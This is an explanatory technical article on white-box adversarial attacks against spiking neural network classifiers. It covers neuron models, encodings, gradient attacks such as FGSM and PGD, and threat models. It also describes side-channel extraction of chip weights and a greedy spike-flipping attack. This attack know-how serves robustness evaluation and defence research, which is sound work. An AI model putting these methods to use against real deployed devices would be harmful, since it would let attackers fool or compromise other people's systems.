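# White-box adversarial attacks on spiking neural network classifiers

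## How a spiking classifier works and what an adversarial example is

In a spiking neural network (SNN), neurons exchange binary spikes over discrete time steps. At each step, a neuron either sends a 1 or sends nothing. The network runs on each input for T steps, and its output depends on which neurons fired and when. A conventional artificial neural network (ANN) passes continuous numbers between neurons and produces its output in a single pass.

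The main attraction of spiking networks is their low energy use. A spike is always a 1, so the hardware can look up a weight instead of multiplying by it, and silent neurons use little energy. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) cites a measurement of 0.66 millijoules per handwritten digit for a spiking network, compared with 111 for a conventional one. On small colour photographs, the spiking network used about a tenth of the energy.

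An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers first studied such inputs in conventional networks and later found that spiking networks are vulnerable to them too. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the model's internals to compute the alteration.

### The neuron

Most spiking classifiers use the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It keeps a running total of its input, the membrane potential, and fires when this total passes a threshold. The tutorial *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) gives the update, for a neuron with a single input, as

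Uₜ = β·Uₜ₋₁ + w·xₜ − θ·Sₜ₋₁

Sₜ = 1 if Uₜ > θ, otherwise 0

U is the membrane potential, x the input, w its weight, θ the threshold and S the output spike. The factor β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the potential that carries over from one step to the next. The last term resets the neuron by subtracting θ from the potential if the neuron fired at the previous step. In a full network, w·xₜ becomes a weighted sum over all the neuron's inputs, most of which are spikes from the previous layer.

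When β = 1, nothing leaks away, and the neuron is called an integrate-and-fire (IF) neuron. Low-power chips often use IF neurons because this avoids the multiplication by β. The drawback is that an old input counts as much as a recent one.

We can see how the rule behaves by calculating four steps by hand. We use β = 0.9 and θ = 1, the settings in *Biologically-Inspired Spike Encoding and Optimization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026). The weight is 1, the input is a constant 0.5 and the potential starts at zero.

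| Step | Left over from before | Input | Reset | Potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.355 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.2195 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.7195 | 0 |

The neuron nearly fires at step 2 and fires at step 3. A soft reset then subtracts the threshold from its potential, which builds up again from the remainder. A hard reset would set the potential to zero instead, so step 4 would end at 0.5.

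Implementations also differ in whether a neuron fires when its potential exactly equals the threshold. The tutorial's neuron fires only if its potential exceeds θ, while the one in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) fires if its potential reaches θ. For example, an IF neuron with the same input of 0.5 and a soft reset reaches exactly 1.0 at step 2, so it fires once in four steps under the first rule and twice under the second.

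### Getting an image in and a label out

An ordinary image has no time dimension, so the network needs an encoding, a rule that turns the image into a signal over T steps. Three are common:

- Direct encoding feeds the same pixel values to the first layer at every step, as real numbers. The first spikes appear only after that layer.
- Poisson (rate) encoding draws a random 0 or 1 for each pixel at each step, with the pixel's brightness as the probability of a 1. A mid-grey pixel might give 0, 1, 1, 0 on one run and 1, 0, 0, 0 on the next.
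- Latency encoding turns brightness into timing: a bright pixel spikes early, and a dark one spikes late or never.

Some inputs are already events, such as the output of an event camera, also called a dynamic vision sensor (DVS). Each pixel in the camera works independently and sends an event when the brightness at that point changes by enough, so the camera has no fixed frame rate. *A Systematic Survey on Event Camera Representation Learning* (2026) defines an event as a position, a timestamp and a polarity, which is the sign of the brightness change. A static scene produces almost no events. Before classification, researchers usually sort the events into a handful of time slices and count them per pixel, which gives integer frames. Many neuromorphic chips accept only spikes, so researchers cap every count at 1 for these chips, which gives binary frames.

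A readout turns the network's output activity into a label, usually with one output neuron per class. A most-spikes readout picks the class whose neuron fires most often. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, write this as the argmax over classes of the spike count. A first-spike readout picks the class whose neuron fires earliest. Some of the most accurate models use no output spikes and read the label from neurons that only accumulate potential.

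The encoding and the readout can be chosen independently, so a network can receive rate-coded inputs while its prediction is read from spike timing. Both choices change what an attacker has to do.

### Training

There are two main ways to get a trained spiking classifier. The first is conversion, in which engineers train a conventional network and copy its weights to a spiking network of the same shape, where firing rates stand in for the original activations. Copying the weights alone reduces accuracy, so they also have to adjust the thresholds relative to the weights. Conversion can also require many time steps, because a neuron that can only send 0 or 1 needs many steps before its rate approximates a number like 0.37. Newer methods restrict the conventional network's activations during training to values that a spiking neuron can express in T time steps, and *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey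 of training methods, credits one of these with the first competitive conversion at T = 4.

The second way is to train the spiking network directly, by backpropagation through its layers and time steps. This requires a surrogate gradient, a smooth function that replaces the spike function's derivative only in the backward pass.

Conversion is still the more reliable way to reach high accuracy. According to *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (2026), converted networks can match the conventional networks they were converted from, while directly trained ones generally fall somewhat short. *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) says this gap is steadily closing. Research on attacks nevertheless tends to focus on directly trained networks. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack* excludes converted networks because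 earlier work had already found them easier to attack.

### The adversarial example as an optimisation problem

Let f be the classifier, x an input that it labels correctly, and y the correct label. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid input that lies within a distance ε of x and to which f gives a label other than y. An image is a valid input if every pixel value is between 0 and 1.

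Whether the label has flipped is a yes-or-no matter, and that gives a search nothing to climb. Attackers therefore work with a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. The attack then becomes

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

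where δ is the change to the input and ε is the perturbation budget. This attack is untargeted: any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a particular wrong label t and minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead.

The bars around δ denote a norm, which measures size. Two norms matter for spiking networks. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. A budget of 8/255, common for photographs, lets every colour value in an 8-bit image change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ0 norm is the number of entries that change. Only the ℓ0 norm is useful for binary frames, because every change to a binary entry has size 1, so an ℓ∞ budget allows no changes if it is below 1 and any changes otherwise.

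Whether an ℓ0 budget is large or small depends on the size of the input. In CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of a standard set of small photographs, each sample becomes ten frames of 128 by 128 pixels with two polarities, or 327,680 entries. A budget of 800 changes is then about 0.24% of the input. Raptis and Stratigopoulos report their perturbations as this kind of percentage.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that small changes to an input can matter because there are so many of them. If a neuron has n inputs with weights of average size m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum grows by ε·m·n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 0.96, which is almost enough to make a resting spiking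 neuron with threshold 1 fire in one step. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum.

### FGSM, PGD and APGD

The same reasoning gives the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, tells the attacker for each pixel whether raising it would raise the loss. If the loss were a straight-line function of the input, the best move within an ℓ∞ budget would be to push every pixel the full distance ε in the helpful direction. FGSM does this once:

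x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted version, which replaces y with the target label t and the plus sign with a minus sign to reduce the loss on t.

Real losses curve, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), whose standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

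xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y)))

Here k counts the steps of the attack, not the network's time steps, and α is the step size. The projection Π clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. The conjecture assumes usable gradients, which their conventional networks had.

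A weakness of PGD is that the attacker must choose the step size α. Auto-PGD (APGD), from Croce and Hein, sets it automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points during the run. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point found. A momentum term adds part of the previous move to each step. The attacker chooses only the number of iterations. On 32 of 43 conventional networks with defences, APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six hand-tuned PGD variants.

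### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies, but papers use different denominators. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image classifiers, counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) divides by all test inputs. Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those. The first method gives 75%. The second gives 80% if the 200 original errors remain errors, because it counts them as successes too. Most work on spiking networks uses the first method. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs the chosen label t.

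*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* reports typical success rates for FGSM and PGD. The test model was a spiking version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, running for four time steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.7% of clean images correctly. With a budget of 8/255 and the same surrogate gradient as in training, FGSM succeeded 52.4% of the time and PGD 99.8%. A low success rate for a one-step attack such as FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust.

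The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples against the current network during training, teach it the correct labels for them, and repeat as the weights change. Mądry and colleagues describe this as two nested searches, an inner one for the change δ that maximises the loss and an outer one for the weights that minimise this worst-case loss. Adversarial training helps but doesn't solve the problem. Their best CIFAR-10 network, which was conventional rather than spiking, kept an accuracy of 46% under their strongest attacks.

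### Why spikes make this harder

FGSM, PGD and APGD all need ∇ₓL, but the true gradient of a spiking network is useless. The spike function is a step function, with output 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Suppose the input of 0.5 to the neuron in the table is a pixel value under direct encoding. Raising the pixel by 6/255 changes the potential at every step, but the neuron still fires only at step 3, so the layers above receive the same signal. Raising it by 7/255 pushes the potential over the threshold at step 2, and the neuron fires one step earlier. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along each path from the loss back to the pixels. Every path runs through at least one spike function, so the product is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image.

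A similar problem can occur in conventional networks. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 defence whose output scores were so extreme that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD failed. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no label, made the attack work again. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The network looks robust because the attack has no useful gradient to follow, but the adversarial examples still exist. An evaluator can look for and repair this fault in a conventional network, but a spiking network has it because of how it is built, so the attacker needs a surrogate gradient to start the attack.

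A small change in the input can still make the output jump from one flat stretch to another. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the neurons that limit robustness in directly trained networks are those whose potential is close to the threshold, because a slight disturbance can change whether they fire. For example, the neuron in the table was only 0.05 below the threshold at step 2.

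## What a white-box attacker is assumed to know

*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran, 2018) was the first study of adversarial examples for spiking networks. Its white-box attacker fully knows the model's parameters, encoding and readout. For most conventional image classifiers, the architecture and parameters would be enough, because the network takes pixel values directly and the largest output gives the label. To attack a spiking network, the attacker also needs to know how the encoding turns the input into spikes and how the readout turns the output spikes into a label.

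The network in that study had two layers, and its neurons fired at random with a probability that depended on the membrane potential. Its parameters included the weights, a bias for each neuron, and numbers that set how a neuron's past spikes affected its potential. In an LIF network, the threshold, leak and reset rule determine how past activity affects a neuron, and designers often set them by hand. Later definitions therefore list these neuron parameters separately from the weights. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) list weights, neuron parameters and architecture, and call this level of access a strong but standard assumption.

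### What goes wrong when one item is missing

The table covers an attacker who knows everything except one item. The numerical examples use the LIF neuron from the earlier worked example (β = 0.9, θ = 1, constant input 0.5, soft reset), which first fires at step 3.

| Missing item | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Weights and biases | The attacker cannot compute a gradient for this network at all, and has to attack a different model or send queries. |
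| Threshold | The attacker misjudges when neurons fire. With an assumed threshold of 0.9, the neuron appears to fire at step 2. |
| Leak | The attacker misjudges how long an input matters. With an assumed β of 0.5, the neuron appears never to fire, because its potential approaches 1 without passing it. |
| Reset rule | Errors build up after the first spike. Over eight steps, the neuron fires three times with a soft reset and twice with a hard one. |
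| Number of time steps | The attacker counts spikes that never occur or misses some that do. If T is 2, the neuron stays silent. |
| Encoding | The attacker optimises the change for a signal that the network never receives. |
| Readout | The attacker may stop too early. Suppose the correct class fires at steps 2 and 6 and a wrong class at steps 3, 4 and 5. A most-spikes readout gives the wrong label, but a first-spike readout still gives the right one. |

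A wrong guess about a neuron parameter does not always make the attack fail, because the attacker still gets the gradient of a slightly different network, and adversarial examples often work on more than one network. But the errors spread, because each layer's spikes are the next layer's inputs. The threshold matters only relative to the weights and biases, so doubling every weight, bias and threshold leaves every neuron firing at the same steps.

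An attacker who knows the target's true number of time steps may compute the attack with more. In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023) computed their attack on a simulation that ran for twice as many steps as the target. On a network with Poisson encoding, this raised the success rate of their version of FGSM from 58.0% to 60.5%. The longer run gave a better estimate of each neuron's average firing rate.

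The readout also determines which loss the attacker should use. For a most-spikes readout, Bagheri and colleagues used the probability of a particular output pattern, in which the chosen class fires regularly and the others stay silent. For a first-spike readout, they used the probability that the chosen class fires before any other.

### The encoder's random draws

With Poisson encoding, the attacker might know only the encoding rule or might also know the random numbers. At each step, the encoder draws a number between 0 and 1 and sends a spike if the pixel's brightness is greater. Suppose the brightness is 0.50 and the attacker knows that the next draw will be 0.52. Raising the brightness by 6/255, to about 0.524, is then certain to create a spike at that step. If the attacker knows all the draws, the network is deterministic for the purposes of the attack.

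An attacker who knows the rule for encoding pixels as spikes, but not the random draws, has to work with probabilities. Raising a pixel by 8/255 creates an extra spike at any given step about 3% of the time, and at least one over four steps about 12% of the time. The attacker needs a change that works on average over many draws, and the same altered image may fool the network on one run and fail on the next.

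Bu and colleagues' attack requires knowing only the encoder's rule, not its random draws. In the backward pass, it replaces the encoder with its average output, which for each pixel equals the pixel's brightness, so the derivative is 1. Knowing the draws would require knowing the state of the device's random number generator, which is a much stronger assumption.

The details of the rule that converts pixels to spikes matter. In Bagheri and colleagues' experiments, the brightest pixels spiked with probability 1/2 rather than the more common 1. An attacker who assumed a probability of 1 would expect twice as many input spikes as the network received.

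### Does the attacker know the gradient?

Researchers disagree about whether white-box access includes the backward function, meaning the surrogate gradient. Bu and colleagues define white-box access as complete access to the model's topology, parameters and gradients. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* describes an attacker who knows the weights, the architecture and the forward function of the neurons, but not the backward function. It argues that engineers use the surrogate gradient only in training, so a deployed device, which runs the network forwards, doesn't need to store it.

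The true derivative of a spike is zero almost everywhere, so engineers choose a surrogate for it, and different engineers could choose different ones. This raises the question of whether the attacker knows which surrogate was used. The question hardly arises for conventional networks, because their activation functions have usable derivatives that anyone can work out from the forward function.

An attacker who has only a description of the forward pass can still build some gradient. Each weight gives the effect of an incoming spike on the potential, and β gives the effect of the previous potential on the current one. The only derivative missing for backpropagation is that of the spike with respect to the potential, and the attacker can replace it with any reasonable function centred on the threshold.

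The rectangular surrogate sets the derivative to 0.5 whenever the potential is within 1 of the threshold, as it is for the neuron in our example, which has a potential of 0.95 at step 2. If the constant input rises slightly, the potential at step 2 rises by 1.9 times as much, because the input arrives at both steps and 0.9 of the first contribution remains. The estimated slope of the spike is therefore 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95. Because the slope is positive, a brighter pixel should help the neuron fire at step 2, and a rise of 7/255 does make it fire then. The attacker needed only θ, β, the weight and the potentials from a forward run to make this estimate.

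Knowing which surrogate was used in training may not help an attacker much, because a surrogate that works well for adjusting weights need not work well for altering inputs. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack* describes a CIFAR-10 network trained with a triangular surrogate. FGSM succeeded 36.3% of the time with the same surrogate and 68.1% of the time with an arctangent surrogate.

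The two sides are closer in practice than their definitions suggest. Bu and colleagues count gradients as part of white-box access, but their attack derives its surrogate from the threshold, the leak and two smoothing constants they chose, without using the surrogate from training. White-box access is therefore best understood as access to the forward pass, with the attacker free to choose the backward function. An evaluator who tries only the training surrogate has not used everything this access allows.

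### Where the attacker can make changes

Two attackers with the same knowledge can differ greatly in power if they can alter the input at different points. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025) distinguish attacks that alter a real-valued image before encoding from attacks that alter the spikes. Event cameras add more points where an attacker could alter the input, because software processes the events before they reach the network.

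An attacker who alters an image before encoding has limited control over how the change varies between time steps. With direct encoding, the same change reaches the first layer at every step. With Poisson encoding, changing a pixel shifts the probability of a spike by the same amount at every step.

The attacker in the 2018 study edits the spike train after the encoder. The images had 256 pixels and the network ran for 16 steps, so the spike train had 4,096 binary entries, and the attacker could flip any of them up to a budget. This is a large advantage under latency encoding. The encoder gave every pixel exactly one spike, so an attacker who alters the image can move a spike but never remove it, while an attacker who edits the spike train can delete it so that the pixel contributes nothing. Spikes may also be hard to move by altering the image. With 16 steps, neighbouring spike times are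 1/15 of the brightness range apart, more than twice a budget of 8/255.

For event-camera data, researchers often alter the frames that software builds from the events. Bu and colleagues and *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack* allow small fractional changes to the event counts in these frames. No set of events can produce a count of 2.03, so this attacker must be able to write to the device's memory after the software counts the events.

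An attacker can change a binary frame only by flipping values between 0 and 1. Someone who controls only the sensor's events can turn a 0 into a 1 by adding one event. Turning a 1 into a 0 can be harder. The software caps counts at 1, so a 1 may represent several events at that pixel in that time slice, and the attacker must delete them all. An attacker who works on raw events also chooses exact timestamps, and needs to know how the software divides time into slices to predict which frame an event will land in.

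An attacker can make some of these changes without touching the device. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe a fixed light source in the camera's field of view, which adds a predictable pattern of events. They also describe a compromised sensor driver that flips a stored set of entries in every input. The driver gives the attacker more control than the light does because it can delete events as well as add them.

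Time also limits an attack that computes a new change for each input, because it has to intercept the input, compute the change and pass on the result before anyone notices a delay. In their 2026 study, Raptis and Stratigopoulos measured the computation time for an attack that drains a device's battery by making the network fire more while keeping its label the same. On a data-centre graphics processor, the computation took an average of 4.6 seconds for a digit recording and about four minutes for a hand-gesture recording, while deployed devices typically process tens to hundreds of inputs per second. Label-flipping attacks face the same delay if they need a similar amount of computation. Universal attacks, which reuse one change for all inputs, are more practical on a live device. In the same study, a single fixed pattern took about a minute to prepare in advance and microseconds to apply.

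### Attackers who know less

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between.

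By removing items from the list above, we get the following cases for a spiking network:

- **Grey-box, without the weights.** The attacker knows the architecture, and perhaps the neuron model and encoding, but not the trained parameters. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, give the example of an attacker who has the hardware specifications but not the model parameters.
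- **Black-box, with scores.** The attacker knows none of the internals but can see a confidence score for each class, and can estimate a gradient from how the scores change.
- **Black-box, with labels only.** The attacker sees only the final label and has to search for the point at which it changes.
- **Transfer.** The attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and uses the resulting input on the target. This may require no queries to the target at all.

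NIST's terminology differs slightly from that of the spiking literature. NIST classes an attack as grey-box if, for example, the attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Someone who extracts a network from a device is in this position, yet *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack* calls the attack white-box. The difference matters little for adversarial examples, because the gradient at a given input depends on the trained network and not on the data used to train it. NIST's broad definition also includes hyperparameters, so it would arguably give the attacker the surrogate gradient from training too.

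If a spiking network was converted from a conventional one, an attacker who has the original network can use it as a very good substitute. The original has ordinary gradients, so the attacker doesn't need surrogate gradients.

### How realistic full knowledge is

Anyone can download a model's weights and code if its developer has published them. This includes conventional networks that someone later converts to spiking ones. If a product uses a published model unchanged, every attacker has white-box access to it, except for any details of the encoding or readout that its makers keep private.

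An attacker can also obtain a device that runs the network. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack* bases its threat model on this case. But someone who owns a chip may not be able to read its memory, and a careful manufacturer will try to prevent it. Researchers have therefore studied side channels, which are physical signals such as power use, timing and electromagnetic radiation that reveal something about a computation.

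The most relevant demonstration comes from Probst, Brosch and Sigl (2023), in *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons within Spiking Neural Networks*. They ran a layer of 100 IF neurons on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and measured its radiation with a small probe. Their attacker cannot read the memory but can choose the input spikes. The method works as follows:

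1. The attacker sends various sequences of spikes to two inputs of a neuron.
2. Each weight has 4 bits, so the two weights have 256 possible combinations. For each combination, the attacker calculates how many bits of the stored membrane potential should change at a chosen moment.
3. The attacker compares these predictions with the measured signals. The combination with the highest correlation is most likely the correct one.
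4. Once the weights are known, the attacker lets the neuron fire and finds its threshold in the same way.
5. With the first layer recovered, the attacker can calculate the spikes that it sends to the second, and can repeat the process layer by layer.

About 2,000 measurements per neuron were enough to recover the parameters without errors. The measurements narrow the threshold only to a range, but any value in that range produces the same spikes. Probst and colleagues note that the attacker could use the resulting white-box model to craft adversarial examples.

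However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had removed part of the chip's packaging and could place the probe close to individual neurons. Measuring the whole chip's power use would not have worked, because the neurons all run at once and their signals mask one another. In the researchers' simulations with 100 parallel neurons, such measurements cut the uncertainty about the two weights from 8 bits to 2 or fewer in only about 4.4% of cases. Their neurons also had no leak, so an attacker facing LIF neurons would have one more parameter to recover.

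Caetano Garaffa, Aljuffri and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing the Secrets of Spiking Neural Networks*, studied the Izhikevich neuron, a more biologically detailed model. They simulated it with every possible weight at several input rates and tabulated how often it fired. Using this table, they correctly inferred three test weights from the input and output spikes alone. An attacker usually can't see the spikes of hidden neurons, so spike timing alone would not reveal a whole network. The researchers therefore trained a conventional network to count simultaneous spikes from the chip's power use. Its accuracy was 100% with up to five neurons on the chip, but about 80% with 60. The method does not yet extract a full network, partly because a count does not show which neurons fired.

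Work on other AI hardware also suggests that attackers can extract a model's details. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on a commercial FPGA accelerator that recovers the architecture of conventional networks from power and electromagnetic signals, because each type of layer leaves a recognisable pattern. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) propose hiding a malicious circuit in a wireless device to secretly transmit the model's weights. This avoids delicate measurements but requires compromising the hardware first.

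Full knowledge is thus possible but often hard to obtain, and many real attackers do not try to get it. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation.

### Why evaluators assume it anyway

NIST accepts that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst-case adversary and evaluate possible defences. An attacker with full knowledge can also run any attack that requires less, so a network that withstands the best possible white-box attack also withstands every black-box and transfer attack with the same budget and point of entry.

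Nobody knows the best possible attack on a large spiking network, so a test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A white-box attack with a badly chosen surrogate gradient can do worse than a transfer attack. In that case the white-box attack was weak, and the evaluator should improve it before drawing conclusions about the network.

The history of conventional defences is another reason for caution. According to NIST, researchers have often tested new defences against weak attackers, and stronger attacks have later broken them. One group defeated 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one. NIST counts these adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence as well as the model, as white-box. Another successful method approximated a defence's unusable gradient in the backward pass, much as a surrogate gradient does for spikes.

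A defence that works only while the weights stay secret is also fragile, because if every unit of a product runs the same network, extracting the weights from one unit exposes them all.

Sorrentino and colleagues point out that research on neuromorphic devices often reports robustness without defining what the attacker knows, can access or wants. These details may affect the result. For instance, random variation in a chip's components might defeat an attacker who ignores it but not one who knows its distribution and averages over it, as attackers already do with Poisson encoding.

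## An attack that searches over individual spikes

The first white-box attack on a spiking network, from a 2018 study by Bagheri and colleagues, needs no surrogate gradient. The attacker tries changing each input spike in turn, calculates how likely a chosen wrong label becomes, and keeps the change that makes that label most likely. This works because the neurons in the study's network fire at random, with a probability that varies smoothly with the membrane potential.

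### The network

The network has one input neuron per pixel, one output neuron per class and no hidden layer. The potential of output neuron i at step t is

uᵢ(t) = Σⱼ αⱼᵢ · (recent spikes of input j) + βᵢ · (recent spikes of neuron i) + γᵢ

Here αⱼᵢ is a list of numbers: the effect of a spike from input j one step ago, two steps ago and so on. The list βᵢ does the same for the neuron's own past spikes, and γᵢ is a bias. The neuron then fires with probability

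gᵢ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−uᵢ(t)))

This function is the sigmoid, so a potential of 0 gives a 50% chance of firing and a potential of 2 gives 88%. Raising the potential from −2 to −1.9 raises the chance from 11.9% to 13.0%, whereas an LIF neuron usually fires at the same steps after such a small change.

The neuron model comes from *Training Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks with First-to-spike Decoding* (Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran, 2017). The model builds each list of effects from a few fixed, bump-shaped curves and learns a weight for each curve, so a connection can learn to act after a delay. The network also learns its biases, which act as firing thresholds.

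### The likelihood of a label

Since there are no hidden neurons, anyone who knows the input spikes and the parameters can calculate the exact probability of any output pattern.

For the most-spikes readout, the researchers give each class m a target pattern. Neuron m stays silent for three steps, fires at the fourth and repeats this, while all the other neurons stay silent throughout. If Sᵢ(t) is 1 where the pattern has a spike and 0 elsewhere, the log-likelihood of class m is

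log L(m) = Σᵢ Σₜ [Sᵢ(t)·log gᵢ(t) + (1 − Sᵢ(t))·log(1 − gᵢ(t))]

For the first-spike readout, L(m) is the probability that neuron m fires first, which is the sum over all steps t of

p(t) = gₘ(t) · ∏ᵣ₍ᵣ<ₜ₎ (1 − gₘ(r)) · ∏ᵢ≠ₘ ∏ᵣ₍ᵣ≤ₜ₎ (1 − gᵢ(r))

The first factor is the chance that neuron m fires at step t. The second is the chance that it was silent at every earlier step, and the third is the chance that every other neuron was silent up to and including step t.

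Suppose there are two classes and four steps, and that at each step neuron m fires with probability 0.6 and its rival with probability 0.2. The first-spike likelihood of m is 0.48 + 0.154 + 0.049 + 0.016, or about 0.70. The likelihood of its target pattern is only 0.016, even though m would fire more often than its rival about 81% of the time. The most-spikes attack therefore maximises a poor proxy for the label. Its objective does not increase when a change makes the wrong neuron fire often but at steps outside the target pattern, so an attack with a more direct objective might need fewer changes.

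### The greedy search

The attacker receives the spike train after encoding and proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the likelihood of every wrong label and choose the lowest as the target.
2. Try every allowed change to a single entry of the spike train, and calculate the target's likelihood after each.
3. Keep the change that gives the highest likelihood.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the altered spike train until the budget is spent.

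An add attack can only create spikes, a remove attack can only delete them, and a flip attack can do either. The budget ε is the fraction of all entries that the attack may change. With 256 inputs and 8 time steps there are 2,048 entries, so ε = 10/2048 allows ten changes.

Bagheri and colleagues aim for the least likely label, an idea they take from earlier work on image classifiers. Any wrong label lowers the accuracy, though, and a more plausible one might take fewer changes to reach. With only two classes, there is only one wrong label to choose.

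Finding the best set of ten flips by brute force would take about 3.5 × 10²⁶ evaluations, while greedy search takes at most 10 × 2,048 = 20,480. The attacker can reduce this further by searching only the first few time steps.

Exhaustive search is practical only for tiny perturbation budgets. *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) reports an exhaustive search on latency-coded digits, using a network with 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps. Checking every way to move one spike by one step took about 5 seconds per digit, and allowing a total movement of up to two steps increased this to about 29 minutes.

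### What greedy search can miss

Greedy search keeps whichever change helps most at the time, so it can miss two changes that help only when combined. Suppose the target pattern needs a neuron to be silent at step 3 and fire at step 4, and the attacker may add two of three possible spikes. Spike A strongly raises the neuron's potential at both steps, B strongly lowers it at step 3, and C slightly raises it at step 4.

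| Added spikes | Chance of firing at step 3 | Chance of firing at step 4 | Chance of the target pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| A | 88% | 88% | 10% |
| B | 0.2% | 12% | 12% |
| C | 12% | 18% | 16% |
| C and B | 0.2% | 18% | 18% |
| A and B | 12% | 88% | 78% |

Greedy search picks C first and then B, and ends at 18%. The best pair reaches 78%, but A looks worthless on its own.

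Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value if the objective is submodular, meaning that each change helps less the more changes the attacker has already made. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that some text classifiers have this property under a simplifying assumption. The example in the table is not submodular, because A helps far more after B than before it. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) also gives a counterexample to submodularity for attacks on images, and finds that a local search that can undo earlier choices does slightly better than a greedy search that only adds changes.

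A search that tests only some of the possible changes can miss a single change that causes an error. In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) took 100 speech recordings, each stored as event counts in 5-millisecond bins, and tested every way of moving one count to a neighbouring bin. The network labelled 84 recordings correctly, and for 13 of these at least one move produced a wrong label. A search limited to the 100 moves per recording that a surrogate gradient ranked highest found a harmful move in only 7 of the 13. In one recording, only one of the 6,941 possible moves was harmful.

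The greedy search of Bagheri and colleagues would try all 6,941 moves in its first round. It might still discard the harmful one, because it selects for the target's likelihood and does not check whether the label has changed.

### Encodings and readouts compared

The experiments used 16-by-16-pixel images from USPS, a standard set of handwritten digits. To compare encodings and readouts, the researchers used the digits 1, 5, 7 and 9, ran the network for 16 steps, and tested budgets of up to about 1% of the 4,096 entries. As a control, they added, removed and flipped spikes at random positions.

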